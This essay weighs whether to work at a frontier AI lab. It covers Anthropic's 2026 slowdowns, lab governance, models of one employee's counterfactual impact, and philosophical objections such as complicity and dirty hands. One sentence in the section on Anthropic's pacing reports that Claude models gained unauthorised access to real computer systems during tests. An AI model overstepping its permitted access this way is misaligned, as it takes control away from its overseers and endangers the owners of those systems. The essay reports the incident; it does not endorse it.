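Anthropic has given up some of its lead. Amodei says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release one generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, selected partners used the model to secure their software. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Delaying the release gave defenders time but didn't necessarily slow Anthropic's research.

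Anthropic also slowed some of its internal work that spring. In April it stopped changing its production training tasks for about a month. It found problems with more than 10% of them and put the faulty ones back into use only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. A lead is supposed to make this kind of work possible, but it wasn't enough. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It thinks flawed training tasks may have been partly responsible.

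In November Anthropic also announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Mathur reports that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. The wait doesn't apply to safety and security research.

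Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much these steps would slow AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown. All the figures are medians from its model:

| Step | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it while AI research is becoming automated | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
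| 60–90 day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

Delaying a training run by six weeks slows Anthropic's progress by only a few days, because its other research continues and the later run can use better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this slowdown. The delay could also be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft, even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

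Outsiders can't easily check either step. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety. Its October share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the delay is probably real. Meanwhile Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading on 19 November.

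Anthropic's use of computing power suggests that safety is still a small part of its research. The company said that about 6% of its AI research computing power went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Some safety work depends more on people than on computing power, so 6% may understate the effort, and one week may not be typical. But a company using most of its lead for safety would probably report a much higher figure.

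Anthropic could also afford to do more. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, after raising $141 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is enough to survive a few slow months. The longer-term pressure comes from its cloud computing contracts, worth around $450 billion over seven to ten years. Anthropic can't cancel most of them, so it needs its revenue to keep growing.

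The evidence shows that Anthropic will make real sacrifices for safety, but these are mostly delays measured in weeks, and mostly on terms it sets itself. That is better than never waiting, but it falls far short of the basic racing model, in which the leader uses its whole lead for safety work.

### Who can make the company slow down

If a company's promises leave so much to judgement, it matters who controls the company. Anthropic's seven founders together control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that this will leave public shareholders with no voice in running the company. The arrangement has a safety advantage, because investors who want faster releases can't vote the founders out, but investors who want more caution can't make the founders slow down either.

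The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose shares carry no right to profits, is meant to provide a check. It elects a majority of the board, and since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust's members look more suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it only has to consult the trust about them.

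The prospectus also shows how competition may limit what the founders are willing to do. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones, expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and supports broader pacing only if the whole industry takes part. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledges new models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Prospectuses list every conceivable risk to protect the company from lawsuits, so this acknowledgment isn't a forecast. Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait alone, which goes a little further than the prospectus suggested.

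In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry shouldn't police itself, least of all on terms set by a company that is winning. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution, and has promised to make safety legislation one of his top priorities. Critics doubt that promise because of what Anthropic has lobbied for. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was a draft that would override some state laws and make it hard for the government to block dangerous models. Bullock thinks the company's lobbying is consistent with wanting to automate AI research with as little oversight as possible.

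Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was meant for discussion and didn't include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes his promise to revise the section on state laws. Amodei has since said that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

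Amodei also answered the broader criticism by listing decisions that hurt Anthropic. The company supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and its biological safeguards are so strict that they frustrate legitimate scientists and help competitors win customers. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices hurt Anthropic a lot, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. The record is mixed enough that Anthropic's response to the next bill will be better evidence than either side's list. Bullock says he will think much better of the company if it publicly backs a strong bill that would constrain its own research.

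### Questions to ask a lab

A candidate can ask any frontier lab these questions. Specific answers with dates and documents are worth much more than statements about culture.

- **If a model failed an important safety test while a competitor was a month behind, what would you have to do?** A good answer points to a written rule that names who decides and applies even if the competitor is careless. "We would take it very seriously" is a weak answer.
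- **When did you last have something ready and wait?** Look for a delay that slowed research as well as sales, and ask what the company learned or fixed in that time.
- **How far are you ahead of the next American lab, and how much of that would you give up?** The company should be able to name a number of weeks or months. If it talks only about China, ask again about its American competitors.
- **Who outside management could stop a training run?** The best answer would be a regulator or an independent board that has the power to do so and has used it. Evaluators who can publish their findings without permission are also valuable.
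- **How much of your research computing goes to safety?** The company should give figures for several periods and explain what it counts. A figure for one good week says little.
- **Which safety practices have you copied from competitors, and which have they copied from you?** A lab that takes part in a race to the top should have examples of both.
- **Which bill that would restrict your own company do you support?** It should be able to name one and show that its lobbyists have said the same thing in private.
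- **What would I be able to see in this job?** Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, where it previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Someone who plans to judge the company from the inside should find out whether the job comes with that access.

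## Estimate what one employee changes

A lab could answer all of those questions well and still gain almost nothing from hiring one more person. The seventh premise is that a single employee changes the outcome. To test it, a candidate has to estimate what would happen if they turned the job down, and whether taking it would make the world safer by comparison.

### Who would do the work otherwise

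The counterfactual effect of taking a job depends on how good the candidate's work would be compared with the runner-up's. People often forget that it also depends on what each of them would do without the job.

Suppose a lab wants someone to test its models for dangerous behaviour. In this invented example, the candidate's work would be worth 10 points at the lab or 6 at an independent testing group, and the runner-up's work at the lab would be worth 8.

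| The runner-up's situation | Total if the candidate joins | Total if the candidate declines | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would otherwise do safety work worth 4 elsewhere | 10 + 4 = 14 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 0 |
| Would otherwise leave the field | 10 | 8 + 6 = 14 | −4 |
| No suitable runner-up, so the post stays empty | 10 | 6 | +4 |

The candidate is the best person for the post in every row, but joining does some good only when the lab has nobody else.

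The runner-up may also go to another lab and take a job there that someone else would have gotten. If labs have a fixed number of jobs, one more good applicant slightly raises the quality of the people hired. If labs hire everyone who is good enough, that applicant adds a whole extra worker.

80,000 Hours thinks the labs are closer to hiring everyone who is good enough. It takes their high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they are short of talent, and notes that an offer is evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person on the list. It also thinks replaceability is too hard to model to deserve much weight. Its view seems right for researchers with rare skills but less convincing for recruiters or IT staff, because a lab can probably find somebody almost as good within weeks.

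The same difficulty arises when people ask whether a whole company does good. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith says he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he adds that a fair comparison must include what all of Anthropic's staff would do instead.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

The organisation's overall verdict on working at a frontier lab is "it's complicated". As a rule of thumb, it advises against work whose main effects include bringing transformative AI closer, at least until somebody knows how to build it safely, though it allows exceptions. It tells people to avoid research that makes models more powerful, as well as sales, fundraising and most support roles, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

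80,000 Hours is more positive about jobs in alignment research, safety policy and information security. People in these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that does harm overall, and 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is worthwhile no matter how irresponsible the company is.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice. In 2023 it expected that many roles advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It also thought people early in their careers should care more about gaining skills and contacts than about the direct effects of their work. In its August 2024 update, it still values skills and contacts but calls the simple argument about acceleration "very powerful". Its job board now lists only safety, policy and security roles at the leading labs, including 39 at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

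Since 2024, post-training has become a major source of AI progress, and it now takes a large share of the labs' computing power. The 2024 advice is therefore outdated in treating work done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, as less likely to speed up transformative AI. In 2026, that part of the advice is no longer a good reason to assume a post-training job is harmless.

80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose cofounder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This connection is a reason to check 80,000 Hours' reasoning, though its advice to avoid most jobs at a lab is unlikely to help the lab recruit.

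In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* announced that the organisation would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Rapid AI progress that year had persuaded it that work on transformative AI now matters far more than work in those areas. That raises the value of safety work inside and outside the labs, so it doesn't by itself favour joining one.

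### What the experts disagree about

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities, and eleven replied. Some see a lot of value in such jobs, while the strictest advise against advancing capabilities and would keep any work that does so private.

Much of the disagreement is about how much one person matters. One expert says that speeding up AI is bad, but that a single engineer's effect is usually small, so better safety research or useful career experience can easily outweigh it. Another replies that the field is small and that top researchers account for a large share of its progress. On that view, a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps both by slowing capabilities work and by speeding up safety work.

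The experts also disagree about which capabilities work is dangerous. One thinks you can tell little from the label "capabilities" and worries mainly about research on AI's bottlenecks, such as making large models cheaper to train. Another cares most about whether the work stays secret, because published methods help every competitor and exciting results attract more competitors.

One expert judges the job by its effect on trust between labs. A capabilities employee who made one leading lab 1% less inclined to expect betrayal by another might do more good than harm, but a 0.1% improvement might be too small to justify the work. Few candidates could say which they would achieve, and the expert advises anyone who can't judge such effects to stay out of capabilities research.

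The survey can't settle the question. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew to have a range of views, and half of them didn't answer, so counting votes would be a mistake. The replies date from 2023 or earlier, before AI wrote most of the labs' code. Only one expert directly considers the argument for helping safety-minded developers in non-authoritarian countries finish first, and that expert calls people who act on it "extremely irresponsible".

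### The argument on the forums

In online debates about these jobs, supporters argue that even a tiny improvement can justify a career. In their view, a researcher who raised a lab's chance of aligning superintelligence from 20% to 20.01% would have achieved something extraordinary.

A critic answered with a calculation. Suppose that researchers outside the labs would solve alignment with 80% probability if they had enough time, and that one solution, from either group, is enough. The lab researcher's improvement matters only in the 20% of cases where the outsiders fail:

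gain = 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 percentage points

If the researcher also speeds up the lab, the outsiders have less time, which matters in the 80% of cases where the lab fails. Lowering the outsiders' chance by only 0.0025 would cancel the gain of 0.002, because 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002.

The result depends heavily on how promising the outside work is. If the outsiders had a 10% chance instead of 80%, the gain would be 0.009 points, and their chance would have to fall by about 0.011 points to cancel it. People who think alignment will look like ordinary machine-learning research therefore tend to favour joining a lab, where the best models are, while those who think it needs slow theoretical work tend to oppose joining.

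Supporters also say that a lab needs its own alignment researchers to put outside discoveries into practice. Critics reply that any competent engineer could follow a complete set of instructions, and that the labs' business interests will keep safety staff from doing the most important work. But nobody has complete instructions for applying research to a new model, so the critics probably underestimate how much expertise this takes.

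The two sides also disagree about whether an employee could warn the public of danger. Someone inside a lab might be the first to see a dangerous result. But labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and an employee who speaks out is unlikely to get a second chance to do so. A new recruit therefore can't count on being able to give such a warning.

Critics add that doing this calculation one person at a time is misleading. A lab can easily replace the first engineer who refuses a job, but if a hundred refuse, it has to go much further down its list of candidates. Collective action can also work from inside a lab, and may have done so in the summer of 2026, when labs paused some work after their employees signed an open letter.

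Carlsmith offers the useful starting assumption that a new employee will strengthen whatever direction the company is already going in. If the company does harm, the employee probably will too, unless their own work pushes the other way. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he doesn't consider that decisive. Much of his doubt about moving there was over whether he could do something more valuable elsewhere.

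### How many days one person adds

Let *d* be the number of days by which an employee brings the frontier forward over their whole time in a job. Estimates of *d* vary enormously.

One expert in the survey compared a single researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, one more average author would bring the frontier forward by about an hour and a half per year. Another expert considered a hypothetical insight that would bring artificial general intelligence forward by six months, which is 3,000 times as much.

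For most employees the figure should be closer to the low end. As an invented example, suppose a lab's speed depends on its research labour and its computing power like this:

speed = constant × labour^0.4 × compute^0.6

Adding one average researcher to a lab of 1,000 increases its labour by 0.1% and its speed by about 0.04%. Over a year, that saves about three and a half hours.

AI now does much of the labour, including writing most of Anthropic's new code, which changes the estimate. Suppose AI systems do as much work as another 9,000 researchers. A new employee who adds only their own labour is then one worker among 10,000 and brings the frontier forward by about 21 minutes a year. But if they direct a team of AI agents as well as the average colleague does, they still bring it forward by three and a half hours.

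Choosing experiments well could save much more time. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that most of the AI researchers interviewed identified the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint on how far advanced AI could speed up progress. In the invented lab, someone whose judgement made its use of computing power 1% more efficient would save about two days a year, 15 times as much as an average researcher.

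Automation therefore probably makes programmers less important and people who set research priorities more important, at least until AI can set the priorities too. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells lab staff that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". That possibility also weakens the case for taking a capabilities job mainly to learn. In a May 2026 podcast episode hosted by Qureshi, 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd described scenarios ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. In the fastest scenario, a graduate who plans to spend five years learning at a lab before moving to safety work may never get to use the training.

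The company's position matters too. Speeding up a lab in second place may not advance the frontier at all, which would make *d* zero. But 80,000 Hours points out that progress at one company can speed up others, by encouraging them to race or because ideas leak. It can also slow them, since companies compete for the same chips, staff and investors.

### A capabilities researcher

Suppose a researcher at the leading lab brings the American frontier forward by *d* days, and Chinese labs gain a share *f* of that by copying the advance. America's lead over China then grows by (1 − *f*)*d* days, and powerful AI arrives *d* days sooner.

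Let *a* be the value of one more day of lead, and *b* the value of one more day for the whole world to prepare. Then

net effect = *d*[*a*(1 − *f*) − *b*]

The job makes the world safer if *a* is greater than *b* / (1 − *f*). The Institute for Progress roughly estimated that copying erases about half the lead that computing power would otherwise give America. If *f* is one half, a day of lead has to be worth more than two days of preparation. If Chinese labs capture three-quarters of each gain, a day of lead has to be worth more than four days of preparation. If copying instead gains them a fixed number of months, an extra advance adds fully to the lead, so *f* is zero and *a* only has to exceed *b*.

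A day of lead could be worth twice as much as a day of preparation. One of the surveyed experts imagined an alignment problem that would take 20 years to solve without a powerful AI to study, or 10 years with one, so a day of study after the AI exists would be worth two days before. If the company spent every extra day of lead on this problem, *a* would equal 2*b*, and if *f* were one half, the job would have no net effect.

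A company that spends only a fifth of its extra lead on safety gets a fifth of that benefit, so *a* falls to 0.4*b*. The other 1.6*b* needed to break even would have to come from another benefit, such as a lower chance that China's government leads. Many people think that is very valuable, but most of the case for the job is then about who holds power.

How a day of lead gets used also depends on politics. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans for different levels of political will. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for focused safety work. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small internal team has limited computing power and little support from the company. An extra day of lead could be worth a lot under Plan C and very little under Plan D, where one more member of the safety team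 would probably matter more.

Whether *b* is positive also needs checking. Suppose five more years of preparation would cut the risk of human extinction from 20% to 10%. Counting only people alive today, each day of preparation would save about 450,000 lives on average. But about 170,000 people die every day, and a safe, powerful AI might prevent many of those deaths, so waiting could also lose lives. If the risk were only 5% and five years halved it, a day of preparation would save about 110,000 lives, and waiting could lose more lives than it saved.

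*b* might also be small or even negative for another reason. If AI research slows while the world keeps building chips, later progress could be faster and more dangerous because researchers would suddenly have far more computing power. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously, although it still considers acceleration a strong reason to avoid most lab jobs. Someone who joins a lab because they think the risk is high will usually have to accept that a day of preparation is valuable.

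Even a small *d* can matter. With a 20% risk and the other assumptions above, bringing AI forward by one hour would cause almost 19,000 deaths on average, before counting any benefit from the lead or from AI itself.

### Why replaceability rarely changes the sign

Suppose the lab would otherwise hire a substitute who does the same kind of work at a fraction *r* of the candidate's pace. Leaving aside what either person would do elsewhere, the effect of joining is

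(1 − *r*) × *d*[*a*(1 − *f*) − *b*]

If the person hired in the candidate's place would do 80% as much, hiring the candidate adds only a fifth of the effect. That makes the effect smaller but doesn't change whether it is helpful or harmful. The same discount applies to the harm of bringing AI closer and the benefit of lengthening the lead, so the candidate can't discount only the harm. This estimate doesn't settle whether "someone else would do it" is a moral excuse.

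The sign can change if the substitute would work differently. Suppose *a*, *b* and *d* are all 1. A careful researcher protects new methods, so Chinese labs capture only 40% of the gain, while a careless substitute would let them capture 50%. The careful researcher's work has a value of −0.4 and the substitute's −0.5, so joining makes things slightly better even though the work itself does harm. But if the careful researcher is also 50% faster, the value of their work falls to −0.6 and joining makes things worse. This is plausible because labs hire largely for ability.

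If seeking dominance provokes sabotage or war, an extra day of lead may do harm, which makes *a* negative. The capabilities researcher then does harm both by bringing AI closer and by extending the lead. Copying by Chinese labs reduces the damage because it shortens the lead.

### An engineer who protects the model

A lab's security engineers protect its model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to develop it. A good security engineer therefore lowers *f* without speeding up AI development.

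Suppose the American frontier advances by *D* days while the engineer is in the job, and the engineer reduces the share that reaches Chinese labs by Δ*f*. Then

net effect = *a* × *D* × Δ*f*

If *D* is 1,000 days and the engineer lowers *f* from 0.5 to 0.4995, the lead grows by half a day. In practice a theft either happens or doesn't, so the half day is an average. For example, a theft might shorten America's lead by 200 days, and the engineer might reduce the chance of it by a quarter of a percentage point.

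The value of preparation doesn't appear in this formula, so the engineer needs only a positive *a*, whereas the capabilities researcher needs an *a* greater than 2*b*. Preventing criminals from getting the model is also a benefit, and might justify the job even if a longer lead did harm.

However, security work can speed up development indirectly. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, which was partly to prevent theft, would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days on Lifland's estimate. If better security work had halved the delay, those capabilities would have arrived about a day sooner. A whole team would share responsibility for that day, so it would only slightly reduce the benefit of one engineer's work.

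Protecting weights also doesn't stop distillation, so someone who wants to lower *f* as much as possible might do better working on defences against distillation.

### An alignment researcher

Alignment research can make models more useful as well as safer. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to help train the model. The method makes models easier to control, but it also helped turn them into popular products and arguably sped up the whole field.

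Let *s* be the direct safety value of a researcher's work, and *e* the number of days by which the work brings powerful AI forward. Then

net effect = *s* + *e*[*a*(1 − *f*) − *b*]

Suppose *a* and *b* are 1 and *f* is one half. If the research is worth one day of preparation and brings AI forward by half a day, the acceleration subtracts 0.25 and the net effect is +0.75. If the safety value is only 0.2, the net effect is −0.05. If *s* is much larger than *e*, the candidate doesn't need to know whether a lead over China is valuable.

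To estimate *s*, a candidate should ask who will use the work and what would happen without it. Developing a method that the company needs to sell its product may add little safety, because someone else would soon have developed it. Work on a problem that doesn't yet hurt sales is less replaceable. For example, a test that detects when a model is hiding dangerous abilities might delay a release, so a company under commercial pressure is less likely to pay for it.

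Alignment research can become more valuable when Chinese labs copy it, because everyone is safer if a Chinese lab adopts a method that keeps its models under control. The same method might also make those models more useful and shorten America's lead, but that could be a good trade for someone who mainly fears a loss of control.

### Changing the inputs

The table below compares the three jobs using invented numbers, with one point equal to the value of one day of preparation. In the first row, *a* and *b* are 1 and *f* is one half. The capabilities researcher brings AI forward by one day, the security engineer adds half a day of lead, and the alignment researcher produces a safety value of 1 while bringing AI forward by half a day. Each later row changes one thing from the first.

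| Change | Capabilities researcher | Security engineer | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| A day of lead is worth 2 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| A day of lead is worth 4 | +1.00 | +2.00 | +1.50 |
| A day of lead is worth −1 | −1.50 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Chinese labs capture a quarter of each gain | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.88 |
| Chinese labs capture three-quarters | −0.75 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
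| The alignment work has a safety value of 0.2 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.05 |
| A substitute would do 80% as much | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.15 |

Whether a capabilities researcher does more good than harm depends mainly on *a*, the value of a day of lead relative to a day of preparation. The share of the researcher's work that China copies determines how high *a* must be for the good to outweigh the harm. Talent magnifies the effect either way, so an excellent researcher who is wrong about *a* does more damage than a mediocre one who makes the same mistake.

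The security engineer's result depends on whether a longer lead is good. The table leaves out the benefit of keeping models away from criminals. If a day of lead is worth −1, the job does more good than harm only if that benefit is worth more than 0.5 points.

The most important factor for the alignment researcher is how much safety the work produces for each day of acceleration. Of the three factors, this is the easiest to investigate before accepting a job, because the candidate can ask what the team has produced and how the company used it. The value of a lead over China is much harder to learn from an interview.

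A job with a positive value may still be worth less than the candidate's next-best option. Suppose the alignment researcher could instead take a job at a government institute, with a safety value of 0.8 and an acceleration of only a tenth of a day. With the values in the first row, both jobs are worth +0.75. If a day of lead is worth 2, the lab job is better, at 1.0 compared with 0.8. If it is worth −1, the institute job is better, at 0.65 compared with 0.25. An alignment researcher who could do good in either place may therefore need a view about the race to choose between them.

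## Weigh the moral objections to taking part

A job can do good on balance and still be wrong to take. Few people would agree to torture prisoners for a dictator, even if they were sure that the next applicant would be crueller. The eighth premise is that building frontier AI isn't wrong in this way, so someone who expects a lab job to reduce the danger may take it. Philosophers worked out several of the main objections in the 1970s, while thinking about weapons research and politics. The objections are most serious for a capabilities job at a leading lab, because the employee helps build the technology they fear.

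### "Someone else will do it"

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examines the excuse of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that somebody else would do it anyway. Glover points out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or the chief torturer for a brutal police force, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs. But he also thinks that consequences decide what is right, so he can't simply dismiss the excuse.

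Glover starts with a weaker version, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one lunch. The bandits begin to feel guilty, so on the next raid each of them takes one bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has hurt no one, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that when small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it.

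An engineer at an AI lab may bring the frontier forward by only a few hours a year, too little for anyone to notice. But if faster progress is dangerous, the engineer is still responsible for a share of the danger. Having only a small effect is a better excuse when the outcome depends on reaching a threshold, as in an election, where one more vote changes nothing unless the result is very close. Work at a second-place lab is a little like this, since it may not move the frontier unless the lab overtakes the leader. But the engineer can't be almost certain of the outcome in advance, as a voter sometimes can.

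The stronger version of the excuse is that taking the job makes no difference at all. Glover answers that this overlooks some effects. Someone who refuses can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job instead might never have considered. They can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Refusing on principle slightly lowers the work's standing among colleagues, while accepting the job raises it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat famously made such a refusal when he left the atomic bomb project.

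Such effects can reinforce themselves, in a process Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too. AI safety is a small field in which people notice where their colleagues go, so each respected researcher who joins a lab may make the next one more comfortable about joining. The effect is largest for well-known people and close to zero for an unknown graduate. Glover accepts that the case for taking the job sometimes outweighs the side effects, for example when the scientist has no influence, a large family and no other offers.

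Glover also considers whether the excuse would do harm if everybody believed it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains the worry that people would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover replies that this would make the reasoning dangerous to spread, but not false. Frontier labs pay very well, so their applicants have a motive to find the excuse convincing. They can guard against this by asking someone with nothing to gain to check their reasoning.

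### George and the keener rival

In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Smart and Williams (1973) took opposite sides on whether only consequences matter. Bernard Williams, who thought other things matter too, described a hypothetical chemist named George, who has a new doctorate, poor health and small children. George can't find work, and the strain on his family is harming the children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will probably push the research along faster.

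A utilitarian, who wants the best total consequences, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams disagrees, because this reasoning makes George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so the right choice for him depends on what the next candidate would do. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons, but the calculation counts his opposition as one preference among many, which he should drop as soon as a rival's enthusiasm makes refusing the worse option. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it separates him from the convictions his actions come from.

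Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 villagers, and their captain offers to free 19 if a visitor called Jim kills one. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it. He doesn't fully explain why the two cases differ, but suggests it may matter that Jim's villagers are real people standing in front of him, while George's possible victims are hypothetical or far away. The possible victims of AI are more like George's.

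George would do good by working more slowly than his rival, whereas someone who takes a capabilities job to lengthen an AI lab's lead has to work at least as fast as the rival would, and preferably faster. A reluctant engineer who takes an enthusiast's place slows the lab down and shortens its lead. A candidate therefore can't claim credit both for holding back dangerous work and for helping America stay ahead. Glover also warns that someone who goes slow on purpose must keep up a pretence for years, and that the dishonesty may spread to the rest of their life.

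Whether the integrity objection applies also depends on what a person cares about most. Someone who has spent years arguing that nobody should build superintelligence, and then helps build it because a Chinese lab might, is in George's position. The objection has much less force for a person who has always wanted powerful AI to arrive safely, because they may see the job as a way to pursue that aim.

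Glover thinks even George should be wary of it. If a refusal makes the outcome worse, other people suffer so that the refuser can keep clean hands. He retells a story from Dostoevsky about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold too, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover also doubts that strong moral feelings are always reliable. Someone may be disgusted by animal experiments and later decide, without losing integrity, that their medical value justifies them.

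Williams had already argued that the charge of squeamishness works only on people who regard their moral feelings as mere discomfort. George is reluctant because he believes the work is wrong, and telling him to ignore his discomfort doesn't show that he is mistaken. A candidate who feels uneasy about a lab job should try to put the underlying belief into words, because "my friends would disapprove" is a much weaker reason to refuse than "nobody should be building this".

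### Doing right with dirty hands

Glover and Williams disagree about which choice is right. Walzer (1973) argues in *Political Action* that someone can make the right choice and still be guilty. He imagines a politician who campaigned against torture and takes office during a wave of terrorism. Bombs will go off in apartment buildings within 24 hours, and a captured rebel probably knows where they are. The politician orders the rebel tortured. Walzer thinks this may be the best thing to do but is still a moral crime, and that a good politician will know he has committed one.

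Walzer relies on a distinction between justifying an act, which means denying that it was wrong, and excusing it, which means admitting that it was. An employee who says "A Chinese lab would have built it anyway" as a justification is claiming to have nothing to answer for, while one who says it as an excuse is admitting to having done wrong under pressure and may owe something to the people they endangered. Candidates should decide which they mean before they need to say it.

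In a firing squad, some of the rifles may contain blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Walzer sees no harm in this if the execution is just. But if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part anyway for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, Walzer says he can't have taken the prisoner's innocence very seriously. Similarly, thousands of people work on a frontier model, and nobody will be able to trace a disaster to one person's code, but an employee who believes the model might kill everyone shouldn't find that reassuring.

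Feeling bad isn't enough either. Walzer distrusts leaders who do terrible things and then talk about how much they suffer, because they set their own punishment. He wants a penalty that other people can see. For a lab employee, that could mean publicly supporting laws that would restrict the employer, or giving up shares in the company.

Walzer's argument gives weaker support to lab staff than to politicians, because lab staff don't act in the public's name and voters can't remove them. Walzer also thinks most people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, so a candidate who declines a lab job for this reason has done nothing wrong.

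Some supporters of racing might answer that the danger from China is so great that ordinary limits no longer apply. Walzer later used a similar idea to discuss "supreme emergency" in war, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. But an emergency has to be close as well as grave, and there is little evidence that China's government is about to use superintelligence to dominate the world, though it might one day.

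### Complicity

An employee who never does anything terrible may still help a company that does. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it. People whose involvement could not affect the wrong are not complicit.

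If a lab is acting wrongly by building dangerous AI, a researcher who designs the training run is one of the wrongdoers. "Complicit" better describes people further from the work, such as a recruiter who fills the training team. But no one is complicit if the lab's conduct is right, perhaps because a worse developer would otherwise win, so the charge of complicity can't settle whether racing is wrong.

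In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the book behind the later article, Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, turns this into a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

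Responsibility depends on whether the person acted freely and what they knew. A bank teller who helps robbers at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but has a responsibility of zero and so deserves no blame. The table applies the formula to three lab employees, using invented scores between 0 and 1 and a badness of 0.8.

| Employee | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
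| Recruiter who wants the company to win the race | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Recruiter who only wants the salary | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Safety researcher who opposes the race | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |

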